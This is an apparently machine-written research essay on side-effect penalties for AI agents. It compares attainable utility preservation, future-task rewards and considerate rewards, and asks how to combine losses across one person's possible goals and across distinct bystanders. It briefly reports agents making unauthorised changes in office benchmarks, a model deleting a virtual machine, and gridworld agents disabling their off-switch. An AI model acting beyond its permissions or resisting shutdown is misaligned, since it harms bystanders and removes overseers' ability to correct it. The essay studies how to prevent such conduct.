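# Possible goals and distinct people: two levels of aggregation in AI side-effect penalties

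## What side-effect penalties add up

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when its actions make other goals harder to reach afterwards. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward describes a task but rarely covers everything the agent should leave alone, and an agent that learns only from the reward has no reason to avoid damaging what it omits. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase in its path, and whose reward doesn't discourage breaking the vase. A designer can add the vase and other objects to the reward by hand, but will still miss some that they didn't think of.

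A penalty replaces this endless list of prohibitions with a general measure of how much harder goals have become to achieve. To compute it, the designer needs a list of goals that someone might have, a way to measure how much harder each one has become, and a rule for combining the measurements into one number. Problems arise at the last step because the list may mix two kinds of goals. Some may be guesses about what one person wants, only one of which will turn out right. Others may belong to different people, all of whom will have to live with the result. Several well-known penalties add up all the measurements without recording which kind of goal each one came from.

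Most of the people in question are bystanders, who are affected by the agent's actions but did not set its task. Tests of current agents already record effects on them. The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 office tasks (email, calendars, support tickets) to 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counted every change the user had not authorised. It found such changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Some of them followed ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On unambiguous tasks, the figure for successful runs was 4.1%. In 7.6% of all runs, an unauthorised change reached someone outside the workspace, for instance through an unsolicited invitation. The benchmark counts breaches of permission, not harm, so it doesn't measure how much a bystander lost. Some damage is clearly permanent,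 though. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which tested agents on Microsoft's Azure cloud service among other systems, GPT-5 deleted a virtual machine by mistake.

### States, values and losses

Reinforcement learning describes the world as a set of states. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, whether the fridge is open, and whether the vase is whole. In each state the agent takes an action, the world moves to another state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less according to the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. A value function V gives this total for every state *s*. A Q-value, Q(*s*, *a*), is the expected total if the agent takes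 action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy afterwards.

A value function can be defined for any goal, not just the agent's actual task. If the goal is written as a reward function, the corresponding value function gives how much of that goal anyone pursuing it can expect to achieve from each state. Breaking a vase lowers the value function for arranging flowers but doesn't change the one for making tea.

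So the basic quantity in a side-effect penalty is a difference. Take the value of some goal in the state that the agent has brought about, and subtract it from the value in a baseline, which may be the starting state or the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

$$\text{loss}=V(\text{baseline})-V(\text{result})$$

Each goal gives one loss. The methods below differ in which goals they include, whose abilities they assume when computing V, and how they combine the losses.

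### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, reward functions R₁ to Rₙ whose only purpose is to measure what the agent's actions make easier or harder. For each of them the agent learns Q-values. Before the agent acts, it compares the Q-value of the action with the Q-value of ∅, the action of doing nothing, and it adds up the absolute differences:

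$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

The size of this sum means little by itself, since one can multiply a reward function by a thousand without changing what it recommends. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could get from the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and multiply by a factor λ that sets how much the penalty weighs against the task reward R:

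$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent waits, and pushing past the vase would change their values to 4 and 11. The differences, 6 and 1, add up to a penalty of 7. Dividing by the scale of 20 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 (the paper's default) gives a loss of about 0.23 in reward. The penalty includes the rise from 10 to 11 because an agent that gains abilities by avoiding its off-switch becomes harder to correct.

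The scale also gives λ a readable meaning. In most of the test worlds the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its destination, and arriving ends the episode. After that no auxiliary goal can yield anything, so the penalty equals the whole scale and the net reward for arriving is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finishes. (One thing to notice about the division is that it divides a total by a total. A goal with large Q-values weighs more than a goal with small ones. That does no great harm when all the goals come from the same random generator, but it would matter if they belonged to different people.)

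Turner and colleagues used random goals. For each trial they drew 30 auxiliary reward functions, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. They ran the agent in five gridworlds, small environments divided into squares, where it could, for example, push a crate irretrievably into a corner or bump into a pacing human. The penalty mostly kept the agent from doing these things, although the rewards were generated without reference to crates or humans, and as few as five random goals were enough. The proposed explanation is that goals are correlated. Spilt paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to do many arbitrary things will probably preserve the ability that matters, even if the penalty doesn't explicitly include it.

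The version of AUP that learns without a model of the environment failed in a world where the agent can disable its off-switch, because a comparison over a single step misses most of an effect that arrives later. In the paper's worked example, the only auxiliary goal is staying switched on. Disabling the switch one step before shutdown incurs a penalty of 1, while a comparison with the shutdown itself would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor used in the experiments. The proposed remedy is a planning version that simulates several steps ahead.

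Taken literally, the goals that AUP adds up belong to nobody, since no one holds a random reward function. *Conservative Agency* describes a process in which designers write a reward, watch the agent, notice their mistake and write a better one. The auxiliary goals stand in for that better reward, which nobody knows yet. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner likewise described the aim as keeping the agent able to do a range of things, while it may remain unaware of the true human goal it should eventually pursue. On this reading, AUP adds up guesses about a single unknown goal.

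Turner's later series *Reframing Impact*, on his website turntrout, claims instead that an agent with no incentive to gain power will preserve "our attainable utilities" without knowing who we are or what we want. The justification now concerns many people, each with something to lose, rather than one unknown goal. AUP needs no new formula for this, because the formula never specified whose goals it was adding. AUP is a flat penalty in the sense that it applies one rule to a single list of value functions and keeps no record of whose they are.

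### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues start from a plain thought about why side effects matter at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment once it has finished. They model this as a current task followed by one unknown future task. At each step the agent receives, on top of the reward for its current task, an auxiliary reward:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^{*}(s)$$

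F(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, and V*ᵢ is the value function of the best policy for that task. D(*s*) equals 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before that, because the discount factor γ is also the probability that the current task continues. The factor β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one, and Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β that still lets the agent complete its current task. Each future task is to reach one particular state, for a reward of 1, and every state is equally likely to be the target. A target that is many steps away has a low value, and a target that the agent can no longer reach has a value of zero. So if the agent breaks the vase, every future task that requires the vase has a value of zero.

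This rewards the agent for the tasks it can still do rather than penalizing it for those it no longer can, but if the baseline is fixed, both lead to the same choices. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a simpler bonus, such as a reward for being able to return to the starting state, fails when the task itself is irreversible. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so the agent loses the same bonus whether or not it also sets the kitchen on fire. A sum over many tasks can distinguish these outcomes because a fire prevents more tasks than a broken egg does.

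The basic form of the auxiliary reward can encourage the agent to interfere with people. If a person is eating the food in the kitchen, every future task that involves the food will soon become impossible, so the agent can raise its auxiliary reward by taking the food away. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, so that the agent gets no extra reward for preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

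F(*i*) is unambiguous, unlike the AUP sum. Exactly one future task will come, F(*i*) is the probability that it will be task *i*, and the sum is an expected value. In the terms used from here on, the tasks are possible goals. Krakovna and colleagues write about what "we may want" from the agent, so it would be natural to treat "we" as a single client who hasn't decided yet. If the client is a household, the formula doesn't account for the fact that its members may want different things on the same evening.

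### Value functions that belong to other people

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people into the formula. In their setting the agent works alone until it finishes, and then others enter the same environment and act by fixed habits of their own. (They point out that real life rarely takes turns like this, with a household robot that works while the residents are away as a fair approximation.) The agent's reward stays as it was, multiplied by a coefficient α₁, until the final step. When the agent ends its work in state *s′*, it receives an extra amount proportional to

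$$\sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

where the sum runs over a finite set of value functions and P is a probability distribution over that set. A second coefficient, α₂, multiplies the extra amount. Alamdari and colleagues call both numbers caring coefficients: with α₂ at zero the agent's reward ignores everyone else, and raising it makes the agent take on more trouble for others.

Alamdari and colleagues deliberately leave open whose value functions the set contains. Each V might correspond to "a different agent", they write, or the set might reflect "all possible value functions of a unique agent, or anything in between". They add that a single V could itself aggregate several agents' value functions, and they count it as an advantage that the designer need not commit to how many agents there are. This flexibility is useful because a designer who has watched a kitchen for a month may know what happens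 there without knowing who does it. But the meaning of P(V) depends on the interpretation. It is a degree of belief if the value functions are guesses about one person, but it can only be a weight if they belong to six people who will all use the kitchen, since all six value functions are certainly real.

The same paper also has a form that records the owners. It numbers the agents *i* = 1, 2, …, with the acting agent as number 1, and gives each its own set of possible value functions. P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that the *j*-th of these is the true one for agent *i*, and the final reward contains

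$$\sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\,V_{ij}(s')$$

The inner sum is a within-person rule, which combines one person's possible goals into one figure, here by taking the expected value. The outer sum is a between-person rule, which combines the figures for distinct people, here by weighted addition. A penalty with this structure is a two-level penalty.

An example with a garden shows what the separate coefficients do. Three agents want to get from one corner of a grid to the exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path runs through a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. If it gives agent 2 a coefficient of 0, it walks through the garden, and if it gives agent 2 a coefficient of 1, it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence, even though it loses 50 points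 by doing so and the fence forces agent 3 onto the longer path as well. The acting agent accepts agent 3's extra steps for agent 2's sake, and this tradeoff is visible in the formula because agents 2 and 3 have separate entries.

When both levels use a sum, the index makes little difference. Multiplying out the brackets gives each value function a weight of αᵢP(Vᵢⱼ) in a single sum, which is the flat form with suitably chosen weights. But the index also makes it possible to use something other than a sum at one of the levels. The preprint of *Be Considerate* gives a version that keeps the expected value inside and replaces the outer sum with a minimum over agents, and the conference version (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) mentions the same idea in a sentence on fairness. Neither reports an experiment with it. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic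 AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) lets the index stand for subgroups as well as individuals, which brings back some of the old vagueness, since the members of a subgroup may want different things.

In the conference paper, Alamdari and colleagues show that the basic version of the future-task reward (without a baseline) is a special case of the flat form when the discount factor is 1. It is also a special case of the indexed form, with every coefficient except the acting agent's own set to zero. On this reading, Krakovna and colleagues' formula adds up the possible goals of only one individual, the robot.

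### The kitchen test

Both AUP and the future-task reward compute their value functions with the agent's own abilities. Q in the AUP formula is what the agent could still get from an auxiliary goal, and V*ᵢ is how well the agent could still do task *i*. If the next person to use the room is shorter, weaker or less healthy than the agent, their losses can differ from the agent's.

In an experiment in the 2022 paper, a robot prepares food in a shared kitchen and someone else cooks after it. Every action loses one point. Alamdari and colleagues compared three rewards: the plain task reward; the flat considerate reward, which includes the next user's value function; and a version modelled on Krakovna and colleagues' approach, which uses the same formula but computes the value function as though the robot would do the next user's task itself. They counted the extra steps each party needed compared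 with doing its task from the initial state without regard for anyone else.

| Reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Robot's own abilities | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next user's abilities | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In each cell, the first number is for the robot and the second is for the next user. An ∞ means the next user cannot finish, and a negative number means the robot has saved them work.

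The two methods differ most in Peanut, where cooking contaminates the kitchen. The robot can clean up in one step, which is enough for anyone without an allergy, but the next user has one and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. If the formula uses the robot's own abilities, the robot stops after one step because it could still cook there, and the allergic user cannot cook there at all. If the formula uses the next user's value function, the robot takes both steps and the user loses nothing. Salt is a milder case, in which a tall robot puts the salt shaker on the top shelf, within its own easy reach, and the shorter person who comes next needs an extra step. In Salad (closing the fridge before the food spoils) and Cookies (preheating the oven), the robot and the next user have the same relevant abilities, so the two methods behave identically.

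The robot in these tests knows the next user's value function for certain, including the allergy. The experiment therefore shows what goes wrong when the formula uses the wrong person's abilities, but not how a robot would find out about allergies. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a mistaken distribution over value functions can lead to harmful behaviour. They did not run AUP in the kitchen, but it has the same problem by construction. However many random goals one drew, its auxiliary Q-values would reflect only the single step the robot needs to clean up the contamination, because the robot, which has no allergy, would be the one pursuing every goal.

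One argument for still using the agent's own abilities is that they require no knowledge of anyone else and bear directly on whether the agent is becoming too powerful to correct. But an agent can stay easy to correct while the allergic cook goes hungry. Turner, writing as turntrout, makes the relevant objection in his own series: "Impact is a thing that happens to agents", and not to the world as such. If so, every loss is a loss to some agent, and a penalty made of the robot's losses measures the bystanders' losses only as far as the two change together.

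Later designs have not settled this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reuses a version of the AUP penalty as one of several strictly ranked utilities, above the task but below obeying commands and preserving the agent's off-switch. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, go part of the way towards a second level. Their agent has one term that averages the falls in value over a set of random goals, as in AUP, and a separate term for another individual, who may be stuck in a large water vat that the agent can smash. Without the separate term, the agent leaves the vat intact and the victim inside. In one layout it rescued nobody without that term, but made the rescue in 99.8% of cases with both terms. However, the term for the other individual uses the agent's own value functions, evaluated at the other's position. Tong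 and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two share an environment and can expect similar results from it. That holds in their world, where they made sure that the agent also gets trapped if it enters a vat, but it fails in Peanut.

### Three rules for several people

Suppose we have reduced each bystander's losses to a single number. Welfare economics, the study of how to judge outcomes for a group from the outcomes for its members, offers many rules for combining these numbers across people. Three of them are enough for most of what follows.

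- The sum rule adds up everyone's losses and prefers the action with the smallest total.
- The worst-off rule, also known as maximin, looks only at the person with the largest loss and prefers the action that makes this loss smallest.
- The Nash product multiplies together what each person has left above some reference level and prefers the action with the largest product.

The Nash product needs more information than the other two rules because it depends on how much each person had before a loss. A loss of 5 reduces the product far more if the person had 6 than if they had 60. There are also in-between rules, such as the generalised Gini rule mentioned in Alamdari and colleagues' 2024 paper, a weighted sum that gives larger weights to people who are doing worse.

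The worst-off rule is easy to confuse with a worst-case rule, which judges an action by its worst possible result, however unlikely. A worst-case rule deals with uncertainty and involves only one person, or none. Both rules take the minimum over a list, and the preprint by Alamdari and colleagues offers such a minimum for the flat form, the lowest V(*s′*) among all value functions with a probability above zero. This is a worst-off rule if the value functions belong to different people and a worst-case rule if they represent one person's possible goals, but the code is the same. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses both rules together in a toy world where a network learns to bring people water. The network assumes the least favourable next state, and when several recipients are affected, it uses the lowest of their scores.

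### Ana, Ben and the robot

We can compare all these rules with one small example. A robot has a job to do in a kitchen that Ana and Ben will use afterwards. The robot knows what Ben wants, but it won't find out until after it has finished whether Ana wants coffee or tea, each of which has probability 0.5. It can do the job in three ways that are equally good for the task. The table shows how much each one lowers the bystanders' value functions relative to the baseline of doing nothing.

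| Action | Ana, if she wants coffee | Ana, if she wants tea | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Action A ruins the coffee, leaves the tea alone and gives Ben a moderate amount of trouble. Action B inconveniences Ana whichever drink she wants and hardly affects Ben. Action C harms Ben but not Ana. The losses already account for what Ana and Ben can do for themselves, so the mistake from the kitchen test does not arise. The example also assumes that a loss of 4 is as bad for Ana as it is for Ben. This is a strong assumption, and Alamdari and colleagues list it among the limitations of their own method, since different agents may earn reward on very different scales and there is no obvious way to choose coefficients that correct for this.

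The table has three columns of losses but only two people. Suppose the middle column belonged to a third person, Carla, who certainly wants tea, while Ana certainly wants coffee. The numbers would stay the same, but the right action might change, because it depends on who bears each loss.

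## Deciding whether a value function stands for a possible goal or a person

Under the sum rule, adding Carla does change the right action. If the coffee and tea columns are two guesses about Ana, each counts for half. Together with Ben's losses, the totals are then 8 for action A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so the robot should choose B. If Ana certainly wants coffee and Carla certainly wants tea, both columns count in full. The totals rise to 12 for A and 11 for B, while C stays at 7 and becomes the best action. A designer therefore has to know what each value function stands for before choosing a rule. Three questions about the entries in the list help to find out:

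1. Is exactly one of these entries true, or are all of them true at once?
2. If this value falls, who bears the loss?
3. Could an answer from someone remove the entry?

For Ana's coffee and tea, the answers all point the same way. Only one entry can be right, Ana bears the loss whichever it is, and she can remove one of them by naming her drink. The entries are possible goals. With coffee for Ana and tea for Carla, both entries are true, a different person bears each loss, and nothing Ana says about herself can remove Carla's entry. Removing an entry here means finding out that it was never true. If Carla says that she can easily do without tea, her loss shrinks, but she keeps her place in the list. (For the random goals in attainable utility preservation, which belong to nobody, the questions apply to whatever the designer takes them to stand in for.)

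Any one of the questions would be enough in cases this clear. They are worth asking separately because their answers can differ, as in the third, fourth and fifth rows of this table.

| Entries | Is exactly one true? | Who bears the loss? | Could an answer remove one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea for Ana | Yes | Ana | Yes, Ana's |
| Coffee for Ana, tea for Carla | No, both are | Each bears her own | No |
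| One visitor out of five | Yes, one visit | Whoever comes | It can rule out a visit, but not a person's wishes |
| Two values that Ana holds at once | No, both are | Ana | No, but she can say how to weigh them |
| Coffee in the morning, tea at night | One at a time | Ana, twice | Only for the time in question |
| Survey shares as a guess about Ana | Yes | Ana | Yes, Ana's |

### The doll and the key

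The flat considerate reward of Alamdari and colleagues weights each value function by P(V). Two of their gridworld experiments use a uniform P, but the weight means something different in each.

In one of them, six agents each want to play with a doll and then leave through the point where they came in, at a cost of 1 point per step. The acting agent is one of the six and goes first. Its reward gives the six value functions equal weight, with a caring coefficient α₂ of 10. If the formula uses the expected value, the best policy leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents. If it uses the minimum, the doll ends up where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest. If it counts only falls in value compared with the initial state, the doll stays where it was, because moving it would be a loss for agent 6. (An acting agent that considers only its own future visits leaves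 the doll at its own door, and one with no auxiliary reward walks off with it.)

All six agents exist and want the doll, so all six value functions apply at once and 1/6 is the weight on each. Taking the minimum is then a worst-off rule. However, Alamdari and colleagues also write about leaving the doll for "the next agent" and describe the value functions in this experiment as possibilities. On that reading, 1/6 is the chance that a particular agent comes next, and taking the minimum is a worst-case rule. The doll would end up in the same places under both readings.

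In the key experiment, the uncertainty is explicit. One of five agents, A to E, will want a package later, and the acting agent doesn't know which, so it gives each a probability of 1/5. After collecting its own package from a locked mail room, it has to leave the key in one of three places. C and D can enter Room 1, A to D can enter Room 2, and all five can enter the common area, which is far away. The acting agent's auxiliary reward is α₂ times the probability that the agent who comes can reach the key, and it loses 1 point for every step. With α₂ at 1, it leaves the key in Room 1, the nearest place, where 40% of the possible visitors can get it. With α₂ at 5, it goes to Room 2, where 80% can, and with α₂ at 25, it goes to the common area, where all of them can.

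Now suppose all five will come. Moving the key from Room 2 to the common area is now certain to help agent E, whereas before it helped E with a probability of 1/5. If E's package matters as much as one of the acting agent's own steps, the move is worth one step in the new case and a fifth of a step in the old one. Under a uniform distribution it counts for a fifth of a step in both cases, so the designer would have to multiply α₂ by the number of people coming. An agent that values every package at one step should therefore behave as it did with α₂ at 1 if a single visitor is coming, and with α₂ at 5 if all five are. The two readings lead to different rooms, even though the rule is a plain sum in both.

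A visitor of unknown identity falls between a possible goal and a distinct person. Exactly one of the five visits will happen, as with possible goals, but each visit would put the loss on a different person. A booking list could rule out four of the visits, but those four people would still have their wishes. With the key in Room 2, agent E has a one-in-five chance of not getting a package, and the others have no such risk. A list that records only "the next user", with five possible goals, hides this difference. It is better to record a person for each value function and the probability that this person turns up. That probability depends on the period covered. If one of the five comes each day, only one will come today, but over a few months all five probably will, and E will repeatedly go without a package if the key is in Room 2.

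### Several values, changing goals and surveys

A single person can also hold several values that are all true. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who judge how an automated rule should decide, for example, which patient gets a kidney. Someone may want the rule both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family, and further questions won't show that either value was a mistake. In the kitchen, Ana may want coffee because it keeps her alert and tea because she sleeps badly. If the robot gives each value a probability of 0.5, it treats the conflict as one that Ana's answer will resolve. It should instead use Ana's own weights for the two values. Flanigan and Si likewise distinguish the problem of finding an external rule that trades off different people's interests fairly from that of learning how one person wants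 to reconcile their own values.

Their model keeps the evidence for each side separate. For a choice between two options, each value contributes its weight times the strength with which it favours one of them. The contributions for one option add up to s⁺ and those for the other to s⁻. Two quantities then describe the person's state:

$$r=s^{+}+s^{-},\qquad \kappa=s^{+}-s^{-}$$

If r is small, little is at stake and the person is indifferent. If r is large and κ is small relative to it, the person is in conflict. Suppose Ana values coffee and tea at 0.5 each. Then r is 1, κ is 0, and she is torn. If she values each at 0.02, κ is still 0, but she hardly cares. A model that keeps only the difference cannot distinguish these two cases.

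Flanigan and Si also reviewed 20 interview transcripts from an earlier kidney allocation study, in which each participant talked through three choices. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 transcripts, and 8 participants showed them on at least two of the three choices.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 20 Malaysian participants questions on local matters, each with three AI-written responses, and asked them to mark every response as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 questions, producing 321 sets of judgments. In 70.1% of these sets the participant accepted more than one response, and for 79% of the questions at least two responses were each accepted by two of the three judges. They give the example of when Malaysia became independent, where 1957 is right for the Federation of Malaya and 1963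 for the formation of Malaysia. The sample is small, and they present the study as a diagnostic exercise, not as an estimate for the country. Accepting two responses also doesn't prove that someone holds two values, since they may be content with either. Still, it is unsafe to assume by default that exactly one entry is true, even when all the entries come from the same person.

If a person's goals change over time, each value function needs to specify when it applies. Suppose Ana wants coffee in the morning and tea at night. Only one value function is true of her at any moment, but by the end of the day she has borne both losses, and asking her at breakfast what she wants doesn't rule out the evening's goal. If action B causes her a loss of 5 whichever drink she wants, she would lose 10 over the day. Giving each goal a probability of 0.5 would yield only 5, which is too low because both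 losses occur in full. Probabilities are right only if the change itself is uncertain, for instance if Ana is thinking of giving up coffee and might have done so by the time the robot finishes.

Survey results can be used as probabilities about what one person wants. If 70% of respondents prefer coffee and the rest prefer tea, a designer who knows nothing else about Ana may assign a 0.7 probability to her preferring coffee. The respondents who want tea will never use her kitchen and have nothing to lose in it. The estimate is only as good as Ana's resemblance to a random respondent. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among East Malaysian respondents, 65% preferred equal treatment, so the national figure would be a poor estimate for one of them.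 Asking the person would be better than using either figure. If a company puts the same robot into a thousand kitchens like Ana's, the survey shares also describe actual users, roughly 300 of whom will be tea drinkers. For each individual robot, the shares are still probabilities about one person.

### What pooled comparisons leave open

So far the designer has known who is who. Often there is only a log of choices without names, and then an Ana who keeps changing her mind can look exactly like an Ana and a Carla who disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much such data can reveal. In their model, many annotators (people who judge options for a learning system) answer the same question, say coffee or tea, and have to pick one. Write +1 for coffee and −1 for tea. Each annotator has an average answer *m*, which is +1 for someone who always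 picks coffee and 0 for someone who picks at random. Three quantities describe the population:

- μ is the average of *m* over all annotators.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of *m* between annotators.
- α is the share of responses that would be neither coffee nor tea if the format allowed it.

The share of coffee in the pooled answers is (1 + μ)/2, so the data determine μ. They leave τ and α open within wide limits: α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ anything up to 1 − α − μ². The range is widest when the answers split evenly. These three populations all produce the same pooled data:

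| Population | Coffee in pooled answers | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | "Neither", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always pick coffee, half always tea | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference and all pick at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based on anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time in one of two such populations, no matter how many answers it uses.

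Asking the same annotator twice helps. The rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator disagrees with themselves, equals τ/2. In the split population this difference is 50% minus 0%, so τ is 1. In the other two populations it is zero. To separate the waverers from the people with no preference, the format also has to let people answer "neither". For this, the kitchen log only has to mark which choices came from the same person, without recording names.

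This also lets us check whether an answer could remove an entry. In the split population, a survey gives a sensible prior for Ana, and asking her once establishes her preference. If everyone wavers, the survey gives the same prior, but her answer today doesn't help predict what she will pick tomorrow.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on data that they generated from their own model. They set up three kinds of question with matching pooled answers. One kind called for averaging out noise, another for serving different people differently, and the third for asking again. A decision rule given only anonymous answers did little better than chance at telling the three apart. It was reliable only when it had both repeat questions to the same person and a "neither" option. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent apart from their stable preference. An annotator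 who remembers the first answer and sticks to it will look more decided than they are, and one whose goals change between answers will look undecided. The paper's general guarantee would require about 9,000 repeated pairs for 95% reliability on a single question of this kind, although the simulations needed far fewer. A high τ doesn't prove a difference in values, because annotators may have understood the question differently.

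Simulations by Flanigan and Si give a further reason to let people say that they can't decide. A learning algorithm had to infer how much weight a simulated person gave to five values from that person's choices. When people who were conflicted or indifferent had to choose anyway, the errors in the weights reached 14 to 24% of the maximum, depending on whether they flipped a coin, followed their most important value or favoured the candidate most like themselves. Decisions based on the wrong weights lost only 0.5 to 2.6% of what was at stake on average, but 17 to 39% in the worst case. When indecision was moderate, an algorithm that could use reports of it had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale that runs to 2. With forced choices, the error was 0.16 even when the simulated people's answers fit the algorithm's assumptions exactly. However, the simulated people reported their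 indecision accurately, while real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

### Keeping each person's judgments together

It is useful to link a person's answers to different questions, as well as their two answers to the same question. Suppose that buying coffee and repairing the grinder are each worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Carla, and that buying tea is worth 1 to Carla and 0 to Ana. A learner that looks at one action at a time can't tell these actions apart, because each is worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other. But coffee and the grinder together give Ana 2 and Carla 0, while coffee and tea give each of them 1. A between-person rule needs these personal totals, and a learner can't reconstruct them from a separate distribution for each action.

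Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this point with sequences of states in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They call the missing information persistent annotator identity. An unrecorded fact about a person, such as being left-handed, affects more than one of that person's judgments. Their method looks for complete reward functions, each of which could belong to one group of like-minded annotators. It starts with a pool of random candidates and puts the recorded preferences in a random order. It drops the candidates that contradict the first preference, then those that contradict the second, and so on until one is left. If all the remaining candidates contradict a preference, it keeps them all. It uses further random orders to select the rest of the next pool, makes small random changes to the selected candidates, and repeats the process. Preferences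 at the front of the order count most, so different orders favour different groups.

In one test, an agent could reach its goal through either of two doors, and two groups of annotators preferred different ones. The method found a policy for each group, while a baseline that trained many policies on the pooled preferences served only one group. In another test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of judgments about the helpfulness and harmlessness of a language model's responses. Compared with standard training, their method reduced the rate at which the reward model could be led to favour harmful responses from 25.1% to 17.6%, but its accuracy on helpfulness also fell, from 68.2% to 66.1%.

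The method's input doesn't include who gave each judgment. The method finds sets of judgments that are consistent with each other, and such a set need not correspond to a person. In the language-model test, the two "groups" are two criteria, and one annotator could apply both on different days. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group is among those the method is designed to find, but this doesn't mean every policy it finds belongs to a group. So the method can produce whole value functions for the list, but the designer still has to ask the three questions about them.

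Some values don't show up in answers to comparison questions, even if one person answers every question. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who mainly wants two goods shared equally between two recipients, but who also slightly prefers a family member. To decide who should get the first good, this person would need to know who gets the second. If the question leaves that open, the preference for equal sharing favors neither recipient, so the answers reflect only the family preference. With unlimited data, a standard learner infers that the family member should get both goods. Flanigan and Si prove that no learner can recover the weight of such a value from comparisons of this kind. They suggest asking people to describe what they care about and using the comparisons only to estimate how much they care about it.

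Preference data also don't show who will bear a loss. In the kidney interviews, the participants made the judgments, but the patients' lives would have depended on them. A value function learned from one annotator may therefore describe harm to someone who never answered a question, and two annotators who disagree may both be talking about Ana. The designer has to identify who would bear each loss from another source, such as a list of who lives in the house or who has booked the kitchen.

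## Combining one person's possible goals

After a designer sorts the value functions by person, some people will still have more than one. Ana has two, one for coffee and one for tea, and the robot needs a single figure for her before it can compare her loss with Ben's. The right rule for calculating that figure depends on why the designer listed several goals for her.

The list may include several goals because Ana has one definite goal and the designer doesn't know which. But a list of goals can also measure how much Ana could do in the kitchen, whatever she comes to want. A designer might care about that even after Ana has asked for coffee, because she may change her mind or like having the choice. Her request removes tea from the list if the list represents the designer's uncertainty, but not if it measures what she is able to do.

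AUP measures ability in order to cope with uncertainty. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues don't assume that the correct goal is among the random ones, so the list can't be a set of guesses with a probability for each. It samples what the agent can still do. (They do let uncertainty in through λ, which they loosely interpret as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong.)

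The future-task reward has the form of an expected value over one unknown task, which fits the uncertainty reading. But its uniform distribution over all states is hard to interpret as anyone's belief, since a household is much more likely to want dinner than to want the robot in a particular corner. Krakovna and colleagues defend their simple tasks by arguing that they cover more complex ones, since an agent that leaves two vases intact can also do a more complex task that needs both. This argument is about ability. Power measures, which average the highest total reward an agent could collect under each of many reward functions, also measure ability, but they become expected values if the distribution of reward functions expresses what the designer believes about the true one.

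### Expected loss

Under the uncertainty reading, the natural rule is to multiply the loss for each possible goal by that goal's probability and add the results. Ana's expected loss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 under action A, 5 under action B, and 0 under action C. If the robot considered only Ana, it would choose C, and it would prefer A to B if C were impossible.

One defence of this rule is that it gives the lowest average loss if a company runs the robot in a thousand kitchens and the robot's probabilities are right. This defence doesn't help much when the robot serves only Ana. If her taste is fixed and the robot keeps choosing A, she loses either 8 every evening or nothing, so her losses never average out to 4.

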